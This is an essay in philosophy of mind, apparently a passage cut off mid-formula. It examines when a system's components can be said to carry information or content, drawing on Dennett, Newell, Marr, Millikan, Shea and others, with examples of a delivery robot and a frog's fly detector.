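- Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. In *The Intentional Strategy* (1997), a reprint of an essay from 1981, Dennett explains how. One works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

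The physical stance is impractical against a chess computer, because nobody could follow the current through every transistor during a game. The design stance requires some knowledge of the program. But any competent player can assume that the machine knows the position and wants to win, and so expect it to recapture a queen.

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is no further question of whether it really has them. The robot that runs from a lookup table would therefore seem to have the same beliefs as the original. An information-level description does not fit neatly under any one stance, because it explains behaviour by the system's internal design but uses the vocabulary of meaning that Dennett associates with the intentional stance.

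### Contents in a dog's brain

Dennett's earliest work is much closer to Sloman's. In *The Mind and the Brain*, the 1965 Oxford thesis that he later rewrote as *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett imagines a scientist who can record all the activity in a dog's nervous system. The scientist puts a steak on thin ice, and the dog refuses to fetch it. The signals from the dog's eyes resemble those produced by earlier steaks. They make the dog salivate and trigger the activity that normally comes before an approach. But other signals block this activity, and the scientist traces them to a structure that developed after the dog once fell through ice.

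Dennett assigns a content to each of these. The visual signals mean something like "there's a steak", and the activity they trigger means "get the steak". The blocking signals mean "stop; it's not worth the discomfort", and the stored structure holds the information that ice with this appearance is too thin to walk on. These contents are a fact, two conflicting instructions and a general rule, in different parts of one brain, and they could be listed in a table like the robot's.

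The content of a signal depends partly on what causes it and partly on what it then triggers or blocks. Dennett relies on the idea that the dog's brain activity is appropriate, without assuming that the dog is rational. A neurologist could in principle predict every signal from the physics of nerve cells without mentioning steak or ice, but could not explain in those terms why the activity suits the dog's situation. To explain that, Dennett appeals to evolution and the dog's history.

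Dennett also thinks that the contents are only approximate. "Beefsteak" would imply that the dog distinguishes cattle from other animals, and "meat" would imply that it recognises part of a butchered animal. A neurologist could invent a language, "Doggish", whose words matched the distinctions the dog makes, but could not translate it precisely into English. Dennett therefore calls content "a useful interpretation of functional capacities" rather than something a brain has in addition to them. Sloman goes further and counts information states as real states of a virtual machine.

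The 1969 book also distinguished the personal level, at which a person feels pain or makes a decision, from the sub-personal level of brains and their parts. Dennett argued there that someone who turns from a person's pain to events in the nervous system is no longer analysing pain. The psychologist Atkinson quotes this passage in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* (1998) and compares Dennett's distinction with one drawn by the philosopher John McDowell. McDowell separates the question of what it is to perceive something or to be undecided from the question of what machinery enables a creature to do so, and holds that a theory of the parts answers only the second. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Personal and sub-personal* (2000), defends Dennett's early distinction and notes that he no longer treats the personal level as independent.

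If McDowell is right, an information-level description explains how a robot can be undecided but not what indecision is. Sloman's case of the robot stuck between two opposed circuits is some evidence against McDowell, because having to hold two options seems to be part of what "undecided" means as well as a discovery about machinery. Pain is a harder case for Sloman, because it is much less clear that the concept of pain requires anything of a system's components.

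By the time of *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett had split everyday psychology into two theories. Intentional system theory describes whole agents and treats their beliefs and desires as abstractions. In this respect they are like an object's centre of gravity, which is useful for predicting when the object will topple but can't be found by cutting it open. Sub-personal cognitive psychology is about concrete states inside the head that carry information and affect one another. It therefore assigns contents to parts, and is the nearest thing in Dennett's mature work to an information-level description.

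The two theories are connected, however, by a standard of rationality. Intentional system theory specifies what a rational agent would do in a given situation, and sub-personal psychology has to explain how a brain comes close to doing it. Sloman's approach does not require this connection. It starts from whatever the components do, some of which may be far from rational.

### Newell's knowledge level

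Newell reached a similar position from engineering. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he begins with the levels at which engineers describe computers, such as electrical circuits, logic and programs. Each level has a medium, such as voltages, bits or symbols, and components that process it. A system's behaviour follows from what its components do and how they are connected.

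Newell proposes another level directly above the symbols. Its medium is knowledge, and the system at this level is an agent with knowledge, goals and possible actions. The agent obeys a single law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. This law correctly predicts that the robot with too little charge for its delivery will visit the charger first, without reference to a map, a battery monitor or a planner.

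Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour. Knowledge in this sense has no internal structure, so questions about where an agent keeps an item, how it encodes it or how long it takes to find it have no answer. Newell also argues that nobody could write down everything an agent knows. For example, a chess position is finite, but a player may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it can do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without limit. If an observer writes down some of what an agent knows as sentences of logic, Newell counts the agent as also knowing everything that follows from them.

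This is plainly false of people, as Newell himself says. Someone who has just read a set of mathematical axioms does not know all the theorems, and someone who has just looked up a telephone number may forget it. He therefore calls the level a "radically incomplete" approximation, meaning that it leaves out whole ranges of behaviour. Even perfect information about what an agent knows and wants may not be enough to predict what it will do. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides the rival whom her lover would have to marry, and she signals to him which one to open. Her knowledge and her conflicting goals do not determine which door she chose.

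Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing exactly the same class of systems. But he read Dennett as saying that the stances exist only in the eye of the observer. Newell held that the levels of a computer are real, and that the existence of a knowledge level is a scientific hypothesis that could be wrong.

### A robot that knows the door is locked

Sloman objects that both theories assume rationality. Real systems use rules of thumb, develop faults and contain bad designs, but their components still hold and use information. An addition to the delivery robot can produce this kind of error.

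Suppose the robot's makers give it a route store to save computing time. Whenever the planner works out a route to a new destination, it saves it. Before planning any trip, it checks the store, and it reads the map only if it finds no saved route. If something blocks the way, the planner finds a detour but does not save it, because the obstacle is usually a person standing in a doorway.

On Monday, the robot delivers a parcel to room 12 through the east door, and the planner saves the route. On Tuesday morning, a caretaker locks the door for a week and sends the robot a message, which updates the map. That afternoon, a visitor asks the robot the way to the annexe. The component that answers such questions reads the map, and the robot correctly tells the visitor that the east door is locked and that the lift is the way in. The robot then sets off with a parcel for room 12 and drives straight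 to the east door. It turns back, takes the lift and delivers the parcel, and an hour later it does the same with another parcel for room 12. But when it gets its first parcel for room 14, which is also in the annexe, it goes directly to the lift.

It is hard to say whether this robot believes that the door is locked. A rational robot that believed this would not keep driving to the door, and one that did not believe it would not send the visitor to the lift or use the lift to reach room 14. Saying that the robot keeps forgetting and remembering only redescribes what it did and gives no basis for predicting what it will do when a parcel arrives for room 16.

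Newell counts a program as lacking some knowledge only if no amount of processing, using the processes and data it already has, could produce the action that the knowledge would lead to. The robot has the corrected map and a process that would find the lift route to room 12 if it ran, so Newell's theory implies that it knows the door is locked. The principle of rationality then wrongly predicts that the robot will take the lift.

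At the information level, the error is easy to explain. The map holds the information that the door is locked, the route store holds a route that goes through it, and the planner reads the map only when the store has no entry. The robot will therefore make the mistake for every annexe room with a saved route through the east door, and for no others. Deleting the entry for room 12 would fix the error for that room only. When the caretaker unlocks the door, the errors will stop without any repair. No component has malfunctioned, and skipping the map saves time on most days. To predict the errors, one has to know which component holds which information and which other components read it.

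### What Dennett and Newell can reply

When a system falls short of rationality, Dennett recommends dropping from the intentional stance to the design stance to find out why. He also denies that there must be a fact about what the whole system believes in such cases. In "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), he discusses a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a 25-cent coin and gives 11 cents change. The boy may have misremembered the price, miscounted the coins or subtracted wrongly, and Dennett thinks there need not be any exact false belief behind the mistake.

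This seems right for the robot as a whole. The information-level description explains why there is no good answer to whether it believes that the door is locked, by showing that two components with conflicting contents control different parts of its behaviour. A description of components might also distinguish the possibilities that Dennett leaves open for the boy. If his memory held the wrong price, he would give the next customer the wrong change too, but a slip in counting might not happen again.

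A more positive reply is that some contents belong to a whole system and to none of its parts. Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for predicting the program's play, but nothing in the program represented that rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together. This differs from the bishop's diagonals because no component computes that the queen should come out early.

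Whole-system descriptions can also show what very different minds have in common. In the 1981 essay, Dennett imagines that Jacques shoots his uncle in Trafalgar Square and Sherlock arrests him, while Tom reads about it in the *Guardian* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four come to believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, although they have had different experiences and perhaps share no internal state apart from that belief. Even an excellent description of Boris's components might not mention what he shares with Tom. Someone predicting what all four would tell the police therefore has good reason to begin with the whole person.

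Newell can reply that he expected people to combine levels. AI researchers, he notes, often use "mixed systems", in which they describe one memory as having a certain body of knowledge and a message as transferring knowledge to another. His example is Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. Its designers divided it into modules called "knowledge sources", such as one for syntax and one for the sounds of speech, which cooperated through a shared working memory. Such descriptions are close to Sloman's. But Newell adds that describing a component at the knowledge level "treats it as an intelligent agent", which is odd for something like the robot's map. The map has no goals and selects no actions. It holds information because of how it is updated and how the planner uses it, and this doesn't require it to be even a very simple agent.

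The knowledge level is also useful before anyone knows what the components are. David Kirsh argues this in his Oxford thesis, *Representation and Rationality* (1983). He holds that states of knowledge are real and not just an observer's interpretation, but that they do not match functional parts one for one, because several parts may use the same knowledge in different ways. A well-defined task limits what could perform it, and studying these limits can guide the search for a mechanism. For example, whatever its components, a robot needs some information about its charge and the distance to reliably avoid running out of power on unfamiliar trips. Kirsh thinks this approach suits vision and muscular coordination better than deliberation, where almost any fact might be relevant.

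### Boxes with contents

In "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism" (1978), the philosopher John Haugeland described explanations that assign contents to a system's parts. His basic unit is an "intentional black box", a device whose inputs and outputs someone can interpret so that the outputs regularly make sense given the inputs. An information-processing system, in his account, is an intentional black box that contains smaller ones, and their exchange of meaningful messages explains what the whole can do. The robot's planner could be such a system if one box in it generated routes, another estimated the charge each route would use, and a third selected one.

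Haugeland keeps a standard of reasonableness but applies it to each component as well as to the whole system. His account therefore handles the robot's mistake better than the knowledge level does. The route store returns exactly the route that the planner saved, and the planner issues steps that follow it, so each component does something reasonable given its inputs even though the robot does something silly. On Haugeland's account, there would be no basis for interpreting a component that produced nonsense most of the time.

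He also distinguishes this kind of explanation from other explanations that mention parts. A bundle of optical fibres transmits a picture because each fibre carries one dot and the fibres are in the same order at both ends. That explains what the bundle does, but the fibres all do the same thing and work independently. In an information-processing system, the parts do different jobs, and some depend on what others produce.

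Robert Cummins had given a more general account of explanation by parts in "Functional Analysis" (1975), which does not mention contents or rationality. Cummins explains a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities that, exercised in an organised way, amount to the original one, as the stages of an assembly line amount to making a car. A component's function is whatever it can do that helps explain the system's capacity. The heart functions as a pump in an analysis of how blood circulates, but its function could be to make a noise in an analysis of how a doctor detects heartbeats. Sloman's descriptions have the same form, but they must also state what information the components hold.

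In a later book, from 1983, Cummins warned that the simpler capacities that make up a complex one need not belong to components of the system. Atkinson quotes his example of multiplying 27 by 32 on paper. The task breaks down into steps such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1, but the person does each step, so the breakdown doesn't show whether the brain has a part for any of them. Atkinson applies the warning to psychologists who explain the mind with box-and-arrow diagrams. People can recognise coffee cups and cakes, but they do not have one visual system for cups and another for cakes. An information-level description makes a claim about components, so it needs more support than a correct list of the steps in a task.

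### Marr's levels and the gap between them

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The highest, which he called computational theory, describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The next describes how it represents its inputs and outputs and the algorithm it uses to get from one to the other. The lowest describes the hardware.

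Marr illustrated these levels with a cash register. It computes addition, which is right for a shop because buying nothing should cost nothing, and neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two groups should change the total. One algorithm adds decimal numerals from right to left and carries digits, and another uses binary numerals. Cogs or transistors can run either algorithm. Marr's levels apply to a single component as well as to a whole system, so they can be used to ascribe contents to components. They do not require that a system act rationally towards its goals, although anyone who asks why a computation is the right one assumes that it suits some purpose.

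In "Explanation in Computational Psychology" (1986), Christopher Peacocke proposed a "level 1.5", between Marr's top two levels, that states what information an algorithm draws on. Gareth Evans's language of 100 sentences shows why this level is distinct from the other two. The speaker with the list and the speaker with the rule compute the same function from sentences to meanings, so a statement of that function does not distinguish them. A description of the algorithm is too fine-grained, because it distinguishes even speakers who draw on the same information. Two speakers who both have the rule might draw on the same 21 pieces of information but use different algorithms, one looking up the name first and the other the predicate.

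Level 1.5 is probably the closest of these proposals to the information level. Both are more specific than a list of inputs and outputs and less specific than a program. But level 1.5 does not describe an architecture. It describes the information behind one competence, such as understanding a language or judging depth. Sloman also wants to know how such a competence interacts with goals, alarms and unfinished plans in the rest of the mind, and what role each content has there.

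### Pylyshyn's functional architecture

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also describes minds at three levels, though they differ from Marr's. At the semantic level, one explains what people do by what they know and want and by the rational connections between these contents. At the symbol level, one describes the expressions that encode the contents and the operations on those expressions, and at the physical level, one describes the brain. Contents thus belong to particular expressions as well as to the person, but explanations at the semantic level still depend on the person being largely rational.

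Pylyshyn needs the symbol level because the semantic level leaves out the form in which people hold information, and that form affects how long they take and what mistakes they make. The encyclopedia article *Intentional stance* quotes his 1989 example of a box that contains only red and blue objects. "All of them are red" and "none of them is blue" then amount to the same thing, but people solve problems differently depending on which they have encoded. An information-level description can capture part of this difference, because one component may hold that all the objects are red while another has to work out that none is blue. It can't predict how many seconds the extra step will take, which depends on the machinery.

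Pylyshyn uses the phrase "functional architecture" in a narrower sense than Sloman does. He means the fixed set of basic operations and resources on which mental processes run, such as ways of storing, retrieving and comparing symbols. This set is like the instructions built into a computer, which stay the same whichever program is running. Pylyshyn does not count a process as part of the architecture if a change in someone's beliefs or goals can alter it in a way that makes sense given that change.

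On that definition, the robot's planner is a program that the functional architecture runs, not part of the architecture itself, since what the planner does depends on the map and the goals. For Sloman, the planner, the map and the goal store are all central parts of the architecture. When the makers add a route store, the robot has a new architecture in Sloman's sense, but in Pylyshyn's sense it may have the same one with a different program. Pylyshyn also needs a single boundary between the mind's programs and the machine that runs them. Sloman allows several layers of virtual machine, each with its own architecture, and thinks that an architecture can change as a child grows up.

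### Intelligent agents inside intelligent agents

All views that assign contents to parts face an old objection. If a planner inside the robot compares routes and decides between them, the explanation seems to put a small intelligent agent, or homunculus, inside the large one. Explaining how the small agent decides would require an even smaller one, and so on forever.

Some theories do fail in this way. If a theory of vision says that the eye sends a picture to the brain and something there looks at it, that inner viewer has to do everything the person did. In the foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's book, Dennett recalls that as a student he wanted to get rid of "the all-too-knowing librarian or clerk or homunculus" who sorts the mind's representations by what they mean. He thought networks of nerve cells could do the sorting if learning gradually selected useful connections, much as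 evolution selects useful traits. He was then equally scornful of theories that replaced the homunculus with a committee, but in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (1975) he called that scorn a big mistake.

Dividing a system into components can explain its intelligence if each component has an easier job than the whole system. One then divides each component into simpler ones, until every job is simple enough for a machine. For example, the robot has to decide whether it can deliver a parcel without running out of charge. The part of the planner that makes this decision only has to compare the charge required, 21, with the charge available, 18. In binary, these are 10101 and 10010. A circuit can compare the digits in pairs from the left and stop at the first difference, which is in the third place, where 21 has a 1 and 18 has a 0. The circuit that compares a single pair of digits holds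 no information about batteries or parcels, and nobody would call it intelligent.

Newell gives much the same answer for his mixed systems. He adds that a simple component can look like a competent agent because its designer has given it very limited goals and surroundings. The answer works only if the jobs become simpler, and someone has to show this for each system. An engineer could show it for the robot by reading the program, but no one has yet shown it for most human abilities.

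The philosopher John Searle objects that the regress does not stop even at the circuits. In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990), he argues that voltages are not intrinsically ones and zeros and count as digits only because some observer treats them that way. This does not bring back the intelligent agent, because the comparing circuit responds to the difference between high and low voltage whether or not anyone interprets it. But Searle is right that simplifying the jobs does not explain where the contents come from. Newell similarly concedes that the knowledge level assumes "aboutness" without explaining it. The circuit would behave the same way if 10010 stood for the number of parcels on board, so something other than its behavior must make 10010 stand for the battery's charge.

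## When a component can be said to carry a content

The example of the comparing circuit doesn't show what makes it correct to ascribe one content to a component rather than another. Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this the "content question" and says it has no agreed answer. Scientists ascribe contents anyway, and sometimes disagree about them. For example, some think certain neurons in monkeys represent another animal's goal, while others think they represent only its movements. The two sides may agree about everything the neurons respond to and cause.

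Philosophers often use the frog to test accounts of when a component carries a content. In 1959 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from fibres in frogs' optic nerves and found some that fire when a small dark object moves across the frog's view. In the simplified version that philosophers discuss, the frog has a single fly detector, whose signal gives the object's position and makes the frog snap at it. The frog usually catches a fly, but it will also snap at a passing lead pellet. When a pellet triggers the signal, the signal is false if it means that there is a fly, or that there is food, but true if it means only that something small and dark is moving.

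### Borrowed and original meaning

A red octagon by the road means "stop" because people have agreed to use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this as an example of derived meaning, which a thing has only because people assign it. Thoughts cannot all get their meaning this way. If a thought were about cats only because someone interpreted it that way, the interpreter's thought would need another interpreter, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have contents that do not come from an interpreter, which philosophers call original or underived.

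Searle argues that computers have only borrowed content. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The replies make sense to people outside but mean nothing to the person, and Searle thinks the same is true of a computer running a program. If he is right, the table of the robot's components describes only what its engineers have in mind, and the robot has no content of its own.

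Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, argues that machines use some of their symbols themselves, unlike a filing cabinet, which contains information that only people use. When a computer's instruction contains the address of a memory location, it directs the machine to that location, whether or not anyone knows what is there. Sloman takes this as the basic kind of reference, in which a symbol refers to something, for a machine, if it makes the machine's activities involve that thing. Similarly, a symbol means that something is the case if, in certain contexts, it causes the machine to do certain things only if that is the case. A symbol refers to a number if the machine counts and adds with it.

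These are the simplest of about a dozen conditions. Others include combining symbols by rules, finding errors in stored information, drawing inferences and forming goals. Sloman thinks it pointless to ask which of them real understanding requires, because different animals and machines meet different subsets. The frog's signal meets few of them, but it directs the frog's own tongue to a particular place, so it has some content that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. Because the frog uses the signal only for snapping, though, these conditions give little reason to say that it means "fly" rather than "food".

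Even in a computer, the way a component is used can leave its content undetermined. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 means true, the circuit computes "and". If 0 means true, the circuit outputs "true" whenever at least one input is true, so it computes "or". Swapping the meanings of 1 and 0 throughout the machine gives a second, equally consistent reading of its logic.

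Sloman uses the rest of the architecture to decide which value means "true". Some machines check their stored statements and discard those that fail, and in such a machine "true" is the value that tends to survive checking. A deeper difference between true and false is that true information generally helps a system achieve its goals. Suppose the delivery robot drives through the east door whenever the entry for "the east door is open" has the value 1, and these trips usually succeed. Then 1 means true, because if it meant false, the robot would keep getting through a door that its map records as shut.

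Appealing to wiring is a good answer to Searle about a machine's own workings, where wiring connects an address to a memory location. It is a less complete answer for contents about the outside world, because no wiring connects a robot's map with room 12.

### Information and recruitment

The most popular way to connect a component to its content has been physical correlation, as Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) sets a strict standard. A signal carries the information that something is the case only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is the case is 1. Suppose that 95 of every 100 small dark things moving around a pond are flies and the rest are specks of dirt. When a perfect detector of small dark moving things signals, the probability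 that such a thing is present is 1, but the probability that it is a fly is only 0.95. The signal therefore carries information about small dark moving things but not about flies.

Under this standard, a signal cannot carry false information. If anything else could set off the detector, the probability would drop below 1 and the signal would not carry the information at all. This is a problem because a state must be able to have a false content, as the robot's map did after the caretaker locked the door.

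Dretske's solution in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) was to add a function that a state acquires through learning. Suppose a young frog has a cell that fires whenever a striped insect flies near but at first has no effect on what the frog does. All the striped insects around the pond are bees. After a few stings, learning connects the cell to a circuit that stops the frog from snapping. The cell was connected to that circuit because it indicated bees, so indicating bees is now its function. If a harmless striped hoverfly later sets it off, the cell misrepresents the hoverfly as a bee.

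Dretske's account suits an information-level description because it ties a component's content to the reason the component has its place in the system. It also excludes correlations the system never uses, such as those that let a researcher decode a fact from a brain that doesn't use that fact. But the account fits the bee cell better than the fly detector, because frogs inherit the connection between the detector and the tongue rather than learning it.

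### Biological function

Another group of theories explains content by the evolutionary history of the frog's parts. On most of these theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the function of a biological part is roughly what natural selection favoured earlier parts of that type for doing. A part can therefore have a function it fails to perform. A diseased pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none. Function in this sense provides a standard of error that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

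Selection is important here, since a thing can persist because of an effect that is not its function. The philosopher Larry Wright defined a thing's function as an effect that explains why the thing is there. A man gripping a live electric pole is a counterexample. His grip lets current through him, and the current stops him from letting go. The grip therefore persists because it lets the current through, but that is not its function. Wright later amended the definition.

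Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) applies biological function to representation. Millikan starts from whatever uses a signal, not from whatever produces it. The signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the user's response to bring the benefits it was selected for. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means roughly that there is food at a certain place, and it is false when the pellet causes it. On this account, a signal can have a content without being reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Millikan holds that the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving was useful only when there was danger.

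Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that selection does not settle what the frog's signal means. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were food, so the frogs that snapped at food were the same frogs that snapped at small dark moving things. The history of selection therefore fits both descriptions equally well. Karen Neander, who also bases content on function, argued that the content should match the features the detector can respond to, which makes the signal about something small, dark and moving. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to meet Fodor's objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

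The objection does more damage to a theory on which every state has one exact content than to an information-level description. Suppose a frog also had a component that tasted each catch and, after several pellets, stopped the frog from snapping at things that looked like pellets. That component would treat catching a pellet as an error, so there would be a reason to prefer "food" to "dot". If no part of the frog treats food and pellets differently, it is more accurate to leave the choice open, as Dennett did with the content of the signals in the dog's brain.

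Theories based on history also imply that an exact copy of a system can lack the original's contents. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by pure chance produced an exact copy of him. A frog made in the same way would catch flies as well as any other frog, but on these theories its detector would have no content, because neither selection nor learning had shaped it. Many defenders of these theories accept this result, but it seems wrong for an information-level description. An engineer who found an accidental copy of the delivery robot would ascribe the same contents to its map and correct the map's errors in the same way. History is better evidence of what a component is supposed to do, and so of whether it has malfunctioned, than of whether it holds any information now.

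### A relation that the system exploits

Shea combines correlation and function, and adds a condition about internal processing. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University who reviewed the book, sets out the account clearly. It has three parts:

- The system has a task function. This is an outcome that it brings about in varied circumstances and that some process has stabilised, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival.
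- The internal state has an exploitable relation to features of the environment that matter for the task. This can be a correlation or a correspondence in structure.
- The system processes the state according to an algorithm, and this processing is crucial to performing the task.

The state's content is then whatever the exploited relation connects it to, provided that relation directly explains the system's success. The frog's task is to get food, and the signal correlates with food, with small dark things and with shadows on the retina. The correlation with food directly explains why snapping feeds the frog, while the correlation with small dark things explains this only because those things are usually food. The account therefore supports "food" over "black dot" as the content, though it does not clearly separate "food" from "fly".

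Structural correspondence applies better to maps. The links between entries in the robot's map match the corridors between rooms, and the planner relies on this match when it searches for a route. One of Shea's case studies is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Relations among these cells correspond to spatial relations among the places. A correspondence counts only if the system uses it, since almost any two complicated things correspond in some way.

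For components such as detectors and maps, this is the most useful of the theories, because it gives an investigator three things to check: a relation to the world, a process that uses it, and a task that depends on it. It is less clear whether the theory covers goals and beliefs. Shea sets beliefs, desires and conscious states aside, and quotes Martin Davies's doubt that correlation and function can explain the contents of beliefs. Stored goals are a particular problem, because "parcel 7 is in room 12" is normally false for as long as the robot has it as a goal. The goal is connected to room 12 through the action it leads to, and a theory has to allow for this kind of connection as well as correlation.

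### Joe Smith and his double

Some contents depend on a system's surroundings, which inspecting the system would not reveal. Sloman's example is information about a particular person, Joe Smith. Suppose an entry in the delivery robot's address list places Joe Smith in room 12, and far away there is an exact duplicate of the building, the robot and Joe. The two robots match in every component, but each has information about a different man. If the first Joe moves to room 15, only the first robot's entry becomes false.

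The robots differ in their causal connections. In the 1985 paper, Sloman argues that a system with no causal links to its environment could have information only about an abstract possible world that fitted its descriptions, not about particular things in this one. The links can be very indirect, as when people think about dinosaurs through fossils or about Julius Caesar through books. Links narrow down what a symbol refers to, but Sloman concedes that they never remove all ambiguity. For instance, the entry for Joe also has causal links to his badge and his computer.

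Sloman compares two machines with nearly the same program. One has cameras and mechanical arms as well as a text terminal, and the other has only the terminal. He believes the second machine can still think about the same world as the first, like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen.

Language models have revived this question, because many of them learned from text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether such a system's states can mean anything beyond what people project onto them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, identifies five positions. They differ over whether the models refer to things or have only inferential meaning, which comes from the relations among expressions. They also differ over whether internal or external causes make reference possible. Sloman's argument supports reference through external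 causes, since people who had seen the Tower of London wrote some of the text about it. It doesn't show how much a particular model can do with that link.

### Egan's gloss

In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan argues that philosophers who propose theories of content are looking for a relation that cognitive science doesn't need. On her view, the core of a computational theory specifies a mathematical function that a mechanism computes and how the mechanism computes it. The theorist then adds contents as a gloss, to show how the computation helps with the task the theorist set out to explain. Egan accepts that the internal states are real and have effects, but holds that which contents they are given depends partly on the theorist's interests.

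The frog's detector, for example, computes a position from a pattern of light. Egan would allow a biologist studying how frogs stay alive to call the signal a sign of food, and another studying how the retina works to call it a sign of a small dark moving thing.

In a reply to his reviewers, Shea addresses two of Egan's criticisms. The first is that Shea's account relies on the theorist's interests without his recognising it. The second is that it leaves contents with nothing to explain. If the signal's correlation with food already explains why the frog gets fed, saying that the signal means food seems to add nothing. In the book, Shea argues, much as Dennett did about the dog, that a purely neural description leaves out why the activity suits the animal's surroundings.

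Egan is persuasive about the choice between "food" and "black dot", where two readings fit the same facts and serve different purposes. Her view leaves much less choice when the component is more complicated. Nobody's interests could make the robot's map a record of chess positions, because that reading would not help anyone predict what the robot will do when a caretaker locks a door and updates the map. People who call the map's content a gloss will therefore usually ascribe the same content to it as people who call it a real property.

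### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that researchers call too many things representations. He says any theory that posits a representation should explain what the state does in the system that makes it function as a representation and not merely as a cause. He thinks many neural detectors fail this test. The movement of a gun's firing pin correlates reliably with the trigger's, and the pin has the function of passing that movement on to the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. The frog's detector seems to be similar, since it links a moving dot to a snap.

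Maps and models are better candidates for carrying content, because a system can use their internal structure as a stand-in for the structure of something else. In *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of a 1989 book, Cummins calls this kind of representation "s-representation", with "s" for simulation. The robot's planner tries out routes on the map before the robot moves, and here the map plainly serves as a representation.

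Simple detectors have difficulty passing Ramsey's test, but the test fits well with Sloman's emphasis on roles. In a frog that always snaps, there is little reason to separate the fact "food there" from the instruction "snap there". Millikan later called such signals "pushmi-pullyu representations" because they combine the two. If a second component stopped the frog from snapping when it was full, the signal could occur without the snap and would look more like a report. The robot's battery reading is even more like a report, because the planner compares it with the estimated energy needed for many different routes. The monitor is a simple detector, but its reading does a job that the firing pin's movement does not.

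### A wall that runs a word processor

Putnam and Searle objected that if we may choose any mapping between physical states and symbols, almost anything computes almost anything. Searle claimed in a 1990 paper that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program.

Putnam's version, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), shows how to build such a mapping. Suppose a program goes through two states in the order A, B, A, B. A rock sits in the sun for four seconds, and because its temperature keeps changing, it is in a different physical state each second: r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order. The same method would let someone ascribe the robot's map to the rock.

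The usual reply is that a program determines what would happen as well as what does happen. Cummins includes this requirement in his account of adding machines. A device adds if we can interpret its button presses and displays as numbers so that entering any two numbers would normally produce the display for their sum. He holds that this is all it takes for the machine to represent numbers. The printed labels are irrelevant, since an archaeologist who dug up an adding machine with mislabelled buttons could still work out which button stood for which number by finding the interpretation under which the machine adds. The mapping for the rock covers only what the rock did in those four seconds, not what it would have done if it had started in state B.

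Chalmers showed in 1996 that it is not quite enough for the labels to be right for every possible starting state of the program. A rock with a clock and a dial that can be set to any position meets that condition. Each combination of dial setting and time is a distinct physical state, so we can let the dial setting stand for the program's starting state and label each combination with the state the program would have reached by that time. The labels are then right for every start, even though the clock only ticks. Chalmers therefore requires that separate parts of the program's state correspond to separate parts of the system, and that these parts depend on one another as the program specifies.

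An information-level description must meet a similar requirement. If someone changes the robot's entry for the east door, the robot should change its routes through that door and keep its other routes. The rock and its clock have no part that works like this. But not every item of information needs its own piece of hardware, since the chess program has information about its bishop's diagonals without a memory cell for them. The more freely an investigator may spread an item over the hardware, the more interpretations become possible, which is why there are proofs that a neural network can be matched to any algorithm.

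More than one reading can also pass Cummins's test. Suppose that on an adding machine the symbol "3" stands for six, "4" stands for eight, and so on. The machine still adds correctly, since 2*n* + 2*m* = 2(*n* + *m*). If the symbol for each number *n* stands instead for 2ⁿ, the same machine multiplies, since 2ⁿ × 2ᵐ = 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Cummins accepts this. In his view, a model may fit one system better than another, but asking which it "really" represents is a misunderstanding.

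### Beliefs that update correctly

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) formalizes the idea of a consistent reading for one kind of content, beliefs that come in degrees. The paper considers a machine that changes its internal state when it receives an input. An interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, expressed as probabilities for some hidden fact about the world. It also attributes to the machine a model of how the hidden fact changes and produces inputs. This model may be wrong about the real world.

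The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes's rule requires. Write P*ᵧ* for the belief assigned to internal state *y*. When there are finitely many states and inputs, the condition is that, whenever input *s* can take the machine from *y* to a new state *z*,

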